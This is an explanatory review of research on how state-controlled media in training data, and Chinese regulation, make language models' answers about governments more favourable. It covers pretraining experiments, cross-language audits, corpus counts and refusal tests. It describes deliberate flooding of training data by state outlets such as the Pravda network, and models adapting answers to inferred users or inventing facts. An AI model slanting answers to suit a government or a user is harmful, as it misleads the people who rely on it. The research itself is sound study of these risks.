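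This figure would be hard to interpret without the other two sets of documents, because any additional Chinese text might change how a model trained on little Chinese writes about China. The general web pages did make the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had a stronger effect than either those pages or the other news. The other news covered similar topics in the same years, so the difference between the two kinds of news probably comes from how the scripted articles present events rather than which events they cover. Comparing the two sets of news understates the influence of state control as a whole, because the state controls the other newspapers too.

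The table shows how the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?"

| Documents added | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 general web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 other state-controlled news articles | No, a socialist state whose political system is "a hybrid" |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, "a democratic country" whose system reflects "people's democracy" |

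The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so the change may be larger than usual. The win rate of almost 80 per cent measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a denial that China is an autocracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. Scripted news in simplified Chinese also influenced answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and had a smaller effect on answers in Korean. English answers shifted as well.

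The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The last text a model is trained on tends to influence it most, and this model was trained on the scripted articles at the end of pretraining, with no other text mixed in. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, only 1.64% of documents match state-coordinated media. If a model were trained on them in random order, the first 6,400 matches would be spread over about 390,000 documents, and a great deal of other text would follow. To save computing power, the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that they don't know how closely any of this resembles the training of a commercial model.

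### The same question in Chinese and in English

If official Chinese text affects answers in Chinese most, commercial models trained on it should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Zhou and Zhang had already found this in GPT-3.5. Waight and colleagues registered their prediction before testing the same model with questions about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated the answers so that both in a pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which responded to the Chinese prompt.

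They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time for the 70 questions about China, but 52.8 per cent of the time for 191 questions about other subjects, which is no better than guessing. The model's Chinese answers were therefore not more positive about everything, and translation didn't make them sound that way.

The researchers then put a larger set of questions, 828 about six countries, to four models and had model judges compare the answers. On China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese-language prompt more favourable in 72.6 per cent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern. Answers about Russia and North Korea were often more favourable in Chinese too, but the figures ranged from 53.5 to 77.8 per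 cent.

GPT-4o judged the answers of the GPT models, and Claude Opus judged those of the Claude models. A judge trained on the same official text as the model it rates may treat official phrases as neutral, and so miss some favourable answers and underestimate the gap between Chinese and English answers. A general preference for China matters less, because it applies to both answers in a pair. Three people also labelled a sample of the pairs, and using their majority labels to correct for the judges' errors hardly changed the results, so the judges' bias can't explain much of the gap.

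*Model Audit* (2026) repeated this comparison with newer models and replaced the single judge with a panel of six from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's peculiarities, but not the effect of errors that all six share. Good Authority reports that the findings held in the reruns, which cover GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok models.

Comparing a model's Chinese answers with its own English answers can't detect a slant that is present in both languages. The pretraining experiment suggests that this limitation matters, since scripted news in Chinese also changed English answers. DeepSeek-R1 is an obvious example, as Waight and colleagues found its answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of their questions, in both languages. Chinese regulation, as well as the corpus, could have contributed to this gap.

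The *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing models with one another. It treats nine models in two languages as 18 players in a tournament and gives each player a strength for each country, using the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A's answer is more favourable than B's = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A player with strength 3 would be more favourable than a player with strength 1 in 75 per cent of comparisons (3 ÷ 4). Each model is compared with two others in the same language, and its Chinese answers are compared with its English ones. These comparisons form a chain that makes it possible to estimate every player's strength without comparing every pair of models directly. An error in one comparison can therefore affect the estimates for models that were not part of it.

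### Questions that users asked

Researchers who write their own questions might choose ones on which the two languages differ most. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

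The researchers also looked at a sample of requests about politics that people made to ChatGPT in Chinese. Half were for text, such as school essays and work documents, 30 per cent were for opinions or information, and 18 per cent were for proofreading, translation or summaries. Any slant in the model's text may therefore reach people who never used the model, such as the readers of a report. The sample shows that people make such requests, but not what they think of the answers.

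### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media influences models through their training data, the same pattern should appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues picked 37 countries other than China that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. Spanish or Arabic would not work, because text in those languages comes from many countries with different media systems.

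Researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to its government than the English answer. In countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while some of the other results leaned slightly towards more critical answers in the national language.

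Press freedom is correlated with wealth, corruption and the amount of text online, so this result has the same weakness as the other comparisons between countries. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, they did not find the same trend, so a general tendency for models to be more positive in the languages of less free countries can't explain the result.

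The researchers also used Spanish and Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. This matters because a gap between English and Turkmen answers could come from unusually harsh English writing about Turkmenistan rather than unusually favourable Turkmen writing. The pattern remained with both languages, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. The Chinese comparison is more informative because Spanish-language journalists may be just as critical of Turkmenistan as English-language ones.

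A shortage of independent text is harder to rule out. If most Turkmen text online comes from government websites, a model will learn official views even if nobody suppresses other writing. In a small study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health information from national authorities also influences models' answers, particularly where few people outside the country speak the language. This suggests that government text can affect answers even when it isn't propaganda. State media control may still be part of the cause in Turkmenistan, but press freedom scores alone can't separate its effect from that of the small Turkmen-language internet.

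Because the paper spent almost a year and a half in peer review, the researchers reran the analyses with current models. The GPT-5.5 chart in Good Authority shows the same relationship for 38 countries, including China, which the researchers added for reference. In the *Cross-National Audit* (2026), the six-judge panel rated most of the new models' answers, but only one judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, rated those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

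In the rerun, the researchers also dropped any question the model refused in either language, whereas the paper's judges had rated refusals like any other answer. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent. If DeepSeek mostly refused the questions that invite criticism, its remaining answers may understate or overstate the gap between languages, and its results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's.

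### Is state media the best explanation?

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and that each result could have a more benign explanation. They rely on inference to the best explanation, accepting the account that best fits all the evidence. This method is reasonable when a decisive experiment isn't possible, but its strength depends on which alternatives the researchers consider.

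A rival explanation is that Chinese speakers write more favourably about their country than English speakers do, even without state influence. This fits the finding that general web pages made answers somewhat more favourable in the Llama experiment, but it doesn't explain why scripted articles had a stronger effect than other news about similar topics. National pride also wouldn't explain why models often describe North Korea more favourably in Chinese. Official Chinese writing about a friendly government could explain that difference, although it was weak in some models.

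A second rival explanation is that models adapt their answers to the user they infer, as Ozerov's test with company locations suggested. Their information about what Chinese users expect could come from many sources besides state media. The Llama experiment doesn't test this explanation, because commercial models have had far more post-training in responding to users than the Llama model.

The evidence is strongest that state-coordinated text is in the training data and can make answers more favourable. It is weaker that this text causes most of the gap in commercial models, because the researchers could not inspect or change those models' training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment on this research and the Oversight Board's, and that Meta declined to comment.

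A more direct test would be to train two models from scratch on CulturaX, one with the 3.1 million matching documents and one without them. If the model without them showed a much smaller gap between Chinese and English, state-coordinated text would be the likely cause. In 2021, Yang and Roberts, who co-wrote the Nature paper, made a simpler comparison of this kind using a censored and an uncensored Chinese encyclopedia. The CulturaX test would still miss part of the state's influence, because removing official text doesn't restore the critical writing that censors deleted.

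### Deliberate influence and live web search

None of the six studies shows that the Chinese government intended to influence American models. Waight and colleagues think the effect has so far been an unintended result of controlling newspapers and websites. They expect governments to start influencing models deliberately, since governments can publish large amounts of consistent text for free, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind paywalls or try to keep AI companies from using them.

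*El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) describes an ambitious plan by the Chinese government to produce and export high-quality training data, which could affect both how capable models are and what view of the world they convey. The plan is not evidence that foreign developers will use the data, or that using it would change their models' answers about China.

State media can also reach users without being in the training data, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns that chatbots frequently direct users to state media because these sites are free to read. Major Western news sites often have paywalls, and most of them block AI companies' crawlers. A company can change which sources its chatbot finds more easily than it can change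 what the model learned in pretraining, for instance by excluding certain sites from the search results.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested popular chatbots with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These results don't contradict the findings of Waight and colleagues, because a chatbot can reject a false story and still describe a country's political system in flattering terms.

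### Do the answers change people's minds?

A slant in a model's answers matters more if it changes what readers believe. Some readers might discount favourable claims about China if they knew that a Chinese company had built the model. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether being told a model's origin changes how persuasive it is. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Some read that it was an American model called DiscoveryAI, and others that it was a Chinese one called ZhengheAI, but everyone talked to GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's initial view. They debated either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

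Participants' average position rose from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's position. The label did not significantly affect this change. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label overall, but the evidence on the surveillance topic alone was weaker. Before the conversation, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese model's integrity and good intentions less, yet they moved towards its position about as much.

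No group skipped the debate, so some of the 10-point change could come from people answering the same question differently the second time. That wouldn't affect the comparison between the two labels. The chatbot also argued openly for a position, which is a larger problem for judging the influence of state media. The Chinese-language answers in the Nature study were replies to ordinary questions, and users may not notice that the replies favour anyone.

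The participants also had to take a side before the debate, and the chatbot argued against that side. Someone who asks how a foreign parliament works may have no opinion to defend and no other source of information at hand. The experiment didn't test that situation, and neither of its topics concerned China.

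## Experiments and counts on training data that can be read

Waight and colleagues could not read the training data of commercial models, so they had to infer what official text those models had learned from. Other researchers, working with text they could read, have trained otherwise identical models on different documents, counted the opinions in published corpora, and removed documents they considered harmful. Most of this work concerns English text and American politics, so it is better evidence about how a corpus can affect answers than about Chinese models.

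### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared what an algorithm learned from a censored source and from an uncensored one. Baidu Baike is a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. Its editors must register their real names, and on sensitive subjects such as national leaders they may cite only government media. Chinese Wikipedia has no such review, but China has blocked it completely since 2015. By 2019 Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries.

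The comparison used word vectors, a technique older than today's chatbots. An algorithm turns each word into a list of numbers (here 300) based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had already run the same algorithm on both encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts took a word such as "election", calculated its average cosine similarity to a set of positive words, and subtracted its average similarity to a set of negative ones. They did this once with themes of Chinese propaganda (stability and prosperity as positive, chaos and decline as negative) and once with a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

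The table gives the differences between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A positive number means the words were placed more favourably in Baidu Baike.

| Group of words | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
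| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The Party shows the largest gap on both measures. The last row is inconsistent, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about dissidents. Of 18 denounced people, 12 had more links from Wikipedia pages than from Baidu Baike pages, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Censoring a person can therefore leave a model with few associations of any kind, rather than negative ones.

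Yang and Roberts then used the vectors in programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained every program on the same hand-labelled headlines and tested it on thousands of others about politically sensitive subjects. The choice of encyclopedia made little difference to overall accuracy (83 per cent for Baidu Baike and 82 for Wikipedia with the best method). But the Baidu versions rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did. One Baidu version labelled "Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human readers labelled it positive. The ratings differed little or not at all for headlines about the Communist Party, although the Party had the largest gap in the vectors. A strong association in a corpus therefore doesn't always carry over to a program's output.

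Because the algorithm and the labelled headlines were the same, the encyclopedias must have caused the differences. It is less certain that censorship caused them. The encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them, since few people in mainland China can reach Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of censorship from the effects of such differences.

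### Partisan news and forum posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran a similar experiment on two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected six similarly sized sets of American text: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. They continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each set, then tested the copies with the 62 statements of the Political Compass. RoBERTa is built to fill gaps in text, so they had it complete the sentence "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

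The models generally moved in the political direction of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to +10. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and 0.61 on the economic axis, while news moved it by 0.64 on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic axis. Feng and colleagues suggest that newspapers write more about the economy, while political arguments on forums are more often about social issues. If so, adding news to a corpus may influence a model's economic answers more than adding forum posts.

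An average economic shift of 0.90 is modest, since Röttger and colleagues later moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 1.7 points just by rewording the question. Training RoBERTa on more partisan text, or on the same text more often, did not make it politically extreme, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

The training text also affected how well the models detected hate speech. After further training for this task, the version trained on left-wing Reddit posts was right about 89.8 per cent of the time when the target was Black people and 85.1 per cent when it was white people. The version trained on right-wing posts scored 88.0 and 86.9 per cent, respectively. Such small gaps would be easy to miss in a test of overall accuracy.

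Each copy of a model started from the same point, so this is good evidence that text can change political answers. One weakness, shared with the later experiment on Chinese scripted news, is that the partisan text came last in training, with nothing else mixed in. Neither RoBERTa nor GPT-2 had the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that post-training might have reduced or strengthened the effect.

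### Counting left and right in whole corpora

Researchers can check whether a model's opinions match the text in an ordinary corpus only if the model's developers have published that corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three such models. In the 2026 revision, these are OLMo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle), Falcon 2 (from the United Arab Emirates) and Pythia (an older research model). The researchers chose them because their corpora are mostly English and do not share datasets. Only OLMo's developers have also published the post-training data and copies of the model from each stage of training.

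The researchers drew random samples of 200,000 documents from most of the datasets and 500,000 from the largest, and processed the smallest in full. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded text in other languages. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the researchers used the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. The instructions defined left and right in American terms, with left meaning Democratic or progressive views and right meaning Republican or conservative ones.

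| Dataset | Used for | Left, % | Right, % | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
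| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Post-training data contained less political content than pretraining data, but that content leaned further left. Developers often have other language models write post-training conversations, so part of the lean may come from those models.

The ratios are approximate. On news articles that people had labelled, the two models together found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the table understates the lean to the left. But they also labelled 14 per cent of the neutral articles as partisan. Most web pages are easier to recognise as neutral than news articles are, but there are so many neutral pages that even a small error rate matters. If the models mislabelled 1 per cent of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as partisan, those mistakes would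 make up about a sixth of all the documents they labelled as partisan.

Ceron and colleagues checked the direction by counting pages from well-known American news outlets. Of the pages from outlets with a political lean, 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning ones. That share is less striking because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79 per cent) counted as left-leaning.

### Opinions on markets, in the data and in the answers

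A left–right label says little about economic policy, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 mini record whether each document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Three of them are about the economy: free markets and deregulation, budget cuts, and a larger welfare state. None concerns trust in government. The score for a dataset is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In the RefinedWeb sample, 397 documents supported free-market policies and 1,153 opposed them:

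(397 − 1,153) ÷ (397 + 1,153) = −0.49

All the datasets leaned against free-market policies and budget cuts and in favour of a larger welfare state. Opposition to free-market policies differed in strength by about a factor of two between OLMo's pretraining data and the two less carefully filtered corpora, RefinedWeb and The Pile.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) analysed 15 topics in C4, a web corpus used to train several older Google models. Language models playing people with different outlooks labelled the documents. The corpus leaned clearly to the left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but its documents on economic topics were fairly evenly divided, a more balanced result than in the other count. The two counts may differ because they used different topics. For example, a news report about a company that overcharged its customers could count as opposition to deregulation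 in one study and not appear at all in the other. Claims about the economic lean of "the web" therefore depend a good deal on how researchers sort the documents.

To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare. They put each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement, which deals with most of the problems of wording. The models' answers mostly leaned the same way as the documents, including against free-market policies. The correlations across the eight policies were as follows:

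| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 before post-training | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 before post-training | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after training on conversations | Those conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after training on preferences | Those preferences | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
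| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Pythia often gave no valid answer, which probably explains its low figure.

Post-training strengthened OLMo's stances but did not reverse any of them. Similarly, in the tests of Qwen on economic findings, much of the lean was present before instruction tuning. These results fit the idea that pretraining sets the direction of a model's opinions, but the evidence on each stage comes from a single family of models.

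### A good match with the wrong corpus

Ceron and colleagues describe the correlations near 0.9 between the corpora and the models' answers as "associative rather than causal". The four pretraining datasets are also very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight policies and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and The Pile. This similarity is a reason to be careful about concluding that the corpus produced the answers.

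Falcon's answers have a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, on which it was trained. Given how similar the two corpora are, its correlation with The Pile must then lie between about 0.84 and 0.91:

0.88 × 0.997 ± √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.997²)) ≈ 0.88 ± 0.04

So Falcon matches a corpus it was not trained on about as well as its own. The correlation can't show that RefinedWeb in particular shaped its answers. It would be about as high if Falcon had learned its opinions from any large collection of English web pages, or if its developers had trained it to express opinions that happen to be common online.

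An earlier study has the same problem. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects like abortion and the death penalty. In a survey, at least 1,500 Americans had answered the same questions about each case. The researchers searched five open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 rate how far each document supported the Court's decision. They checked whether the models' answers were closer to the documents or to the survey.

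The two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training corpus, and no significant correlation with the survey respondents. The researchers also tested whether such gaps were larger than chance would produce, which matters with only 32 cases. The gaps for OLMo were, but the gap for Llama 3 70B was not. Its answers had a correlation of 0.53 with a web corpus similar to its own and 0.48 with Democratic respondents.

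GPT-4o's answers also matched the open corpora better than they matched public opinion. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data, so the match can't show that any of these corpora influenced it. Most other models' answers correlated significantly with three corpora, but the answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of them. Xu and colleagues suspect that text in other languages gave BLOOMZ different political leanings, which would be relevant to Chinese models, but they did not test this.

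The labelling method may also raise the correlations. In both studies, language models decided what the documents supported. If a labelling model tends to read ambiguous articles as agreeing with its own position, the corpus's score partly measures that model's opinions, and other models with similar opinions will seem to match the corpus. Both teams found reasonable agreement between the models' labels and human ones, but this doesn't rule out such a bias. Having people label a few thousand documents would show how large the bias is.

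### How much state media is in web text

Counting documents can also show where official text is concentrated. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media websites, in 114 languages, in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open web-crawl corpora. State media here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the researchers used an existing database to separate government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones.

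In English, controlled and independent state media together make up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the pages in each crawl. The share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the recent rise came from a fall in pages from independent outlets, probably because they blocked the crawlers. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year, and the American government's foreign broadcasters were reclassified as controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

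| Language | State media, % of all pages | Of which controlled, % |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7 | 0 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

The share is 1.0 per cent in Russian and only 0.2 per cent in Chinese, because both languages have so much other text online. The 2025 labels count Radio Free Asia, an American government broadcaster with a long-running Uyghur service, as controlled. The Uyghur figure may include its text, so it can't be read as a measure of Chinese influence alone.

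The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64 per cent of documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media, but it agrees with their count for known government or news sites. Matches on those sites make up about 0.2 per cent of all the documents (12 per cent of 1.64). The two corpora differ, so the agreement is partly luck.

Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles along with questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them, most strongly when the articles were in English. In half of the 16 combinations tested, the articles also made the models agree less often with Wikipedia about who controls a territory. Li and colleagues did not train any model on the articles, so the results are evidence about chatbots that search the web before they answer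 and don't show what the same articles do in a training corpus.

### Removing Russian propaganda from a corpus

Developers who think that state media distort a model's answers can remove that text before training. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, did this for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the company first removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. The removed sites included the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers.

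They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. So they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. They justified this by citing Russian law, under which public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison. So Russian text about the war is one-sided because the state punishes opposition, not because all Russians agree.

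The second filter is crude because it removes documents by subject rather than opinion. A Russian journalist's criticism of the invasion uses much the same vocabulary as a defence of it, so the filter probably deleted both. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. The model can also learn about the war from the Ukrainian, Polish or English text in its training data, and this could affect its answers in Russian, as Chinese scripted news affected answers in other languages.

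Nobody has measured whether the filtering changed the model's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues tested grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation, but not political bias, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They say suitable bias tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. Training an unfiltered copy for comparison would also have cost too much, and without one, even a neutral answer about Crimea would not show that the filter worked.

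### The price of a direct test

To test the effect of any source directly, researchers could follow the plan suggested for CulturaX and train one model with the text and one without it, keeping everything else the same, including the post-training. They should also replace the deleted documents with others on the same subjects. Otherwise the second model will know less about, say, the Chinese economy, and its vague answers could be mistaken for more critical ones. Censorship may make good replacements hard to find in Chinese.

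Training TildeOpen on 2 trillion tokens took about 1.5 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). The cost of training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the cost of smaller models can be estimated from TildeOpen's. The prices below assume $2 per GPU-hour.

| Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
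| 30 billion | 2 trillion | 1,500,000 | $3 million |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 175,000 | $350,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | $5,000 |

One pair is not enough, because two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same documents. With three models of each kind, the experiment would cost about $18 million at the largest size, $2.1 million at the middle size and $30,000 at the smallest. The leading companies could easily afford any of these, and a university group could afford the smallest. But very small models often answer political questions inconsistently, and an effect found in them might be weaker or stronger in a model thirty times the size.

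As a compromise, researchers could repeat only the final part of OLMo's pretraining, with and without a chosen source, and then give both versions the same post-training. That part used only about a tenth of the computing power, and researchers could start from the copies that OLMo's developers publish from the middle of training. This would test the text in a realistic mixture, which the experiments with partisan news and Chinese scripts did not do, though both versions would already have learned from any copies of the text that appeared earlier in pretraining.

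## Regulation and developer choices as a rival explanation

Developers' decisions after pretraining, as well as the training corpus, could explain why models differ. Developers decide which answers to reward, which questions the model should refuse and what the finished service should block. Chinese law requires some of these decisions. Such decisions could account for results that the corpus explains less easily, such as DeepSeek-R1's favourable answers about China in English as well as in Chinese.

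### What Chinese rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, and exempt research that isn't offered to the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes prosperity, patriotism and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter.

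Technical standards set measurable thresholds for these duties. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe the requirements of February 2024, under which a provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model is tested on at least 300 questions from each set. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a model that refused everything political would fail.

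*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has applied since November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. At least 90 per cent of a model's output must be free of 31 listed risks. Testers measure this before any other processing of the output, so a company can't meet the requirement with a filter in its app. The standard is formally a recommendation, and its American translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts.

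The standard also requires developers to filter all training data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". According to Ito and Takaguchi, the 2024 requirements also kept Wikipedia out of the corpus because China blocks it. Regulation and training data are therefore not entirely separate causes. If a Chinese model gives favourable answers because its corpus contains little criticism of the government, regulation may be why the criticism is missing.

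None of these rules requires a model to take a side on pensions or the minimum wage. If regulation causes the differences between Chinese and American models, they should be large on questions about the Chinese government and small on ordinary economic policy, which is roughly what the studies have found. A corpus with a lot of state media could produce a similar pattern, so these findings don't show which cause matters more.

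### Audits, campaigns and a fall in the share price

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leaves companies to do the censoring and then checks on them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 AI services completed the filing process in 2024, and that the regulator's teams have audited models with a focus on politically sensitive questions. The regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. It publicly reported that, in the campaign, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

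Penalties range from a warning to an order to suspend the service, and other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, allow further punishment. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. In October 2023, shares in iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell by nearly 10 per cent after its model described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". To avoid similar losses, developers may restrict their models more than regulators require.

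### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China withhold more political information than others. Their 145 questions came from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked nine models each question in 100 separate conversations. The models date from 2023 and 2025, so none is current.

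A reply counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained typical refusal phrases. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. For example, a correct answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Origin | Refused, % | Completely inaccurate, % |
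|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32 | between 8 and 22 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10 | 8 |
| Five models (GPT and Llama 2) | United States | 0 to 2.8 | 6 to 10 |

BaiChuan and ChatGLM have the same inaccuracy rate, but BaiChuan answered far fewer questions. If the percentages refer to all replies, about 21 per cent of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate (8.3 ÷ 39.8), compared with 9 per cent for ChatGLM and 34 per cent for DeepSeek. In that case, BaiChuan was much less reliable than its inaccuracy rate alone suggests.

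In some inaccurate answers, the models disputed the question. In others, they left out important information or invented facts. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the blocking of foreign sites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

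### Could something other than regulation explain the refusals?

Pan and Xu looked for other explanations in three ways, starting with language. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and others. The language of the question can't explain most of that gap.

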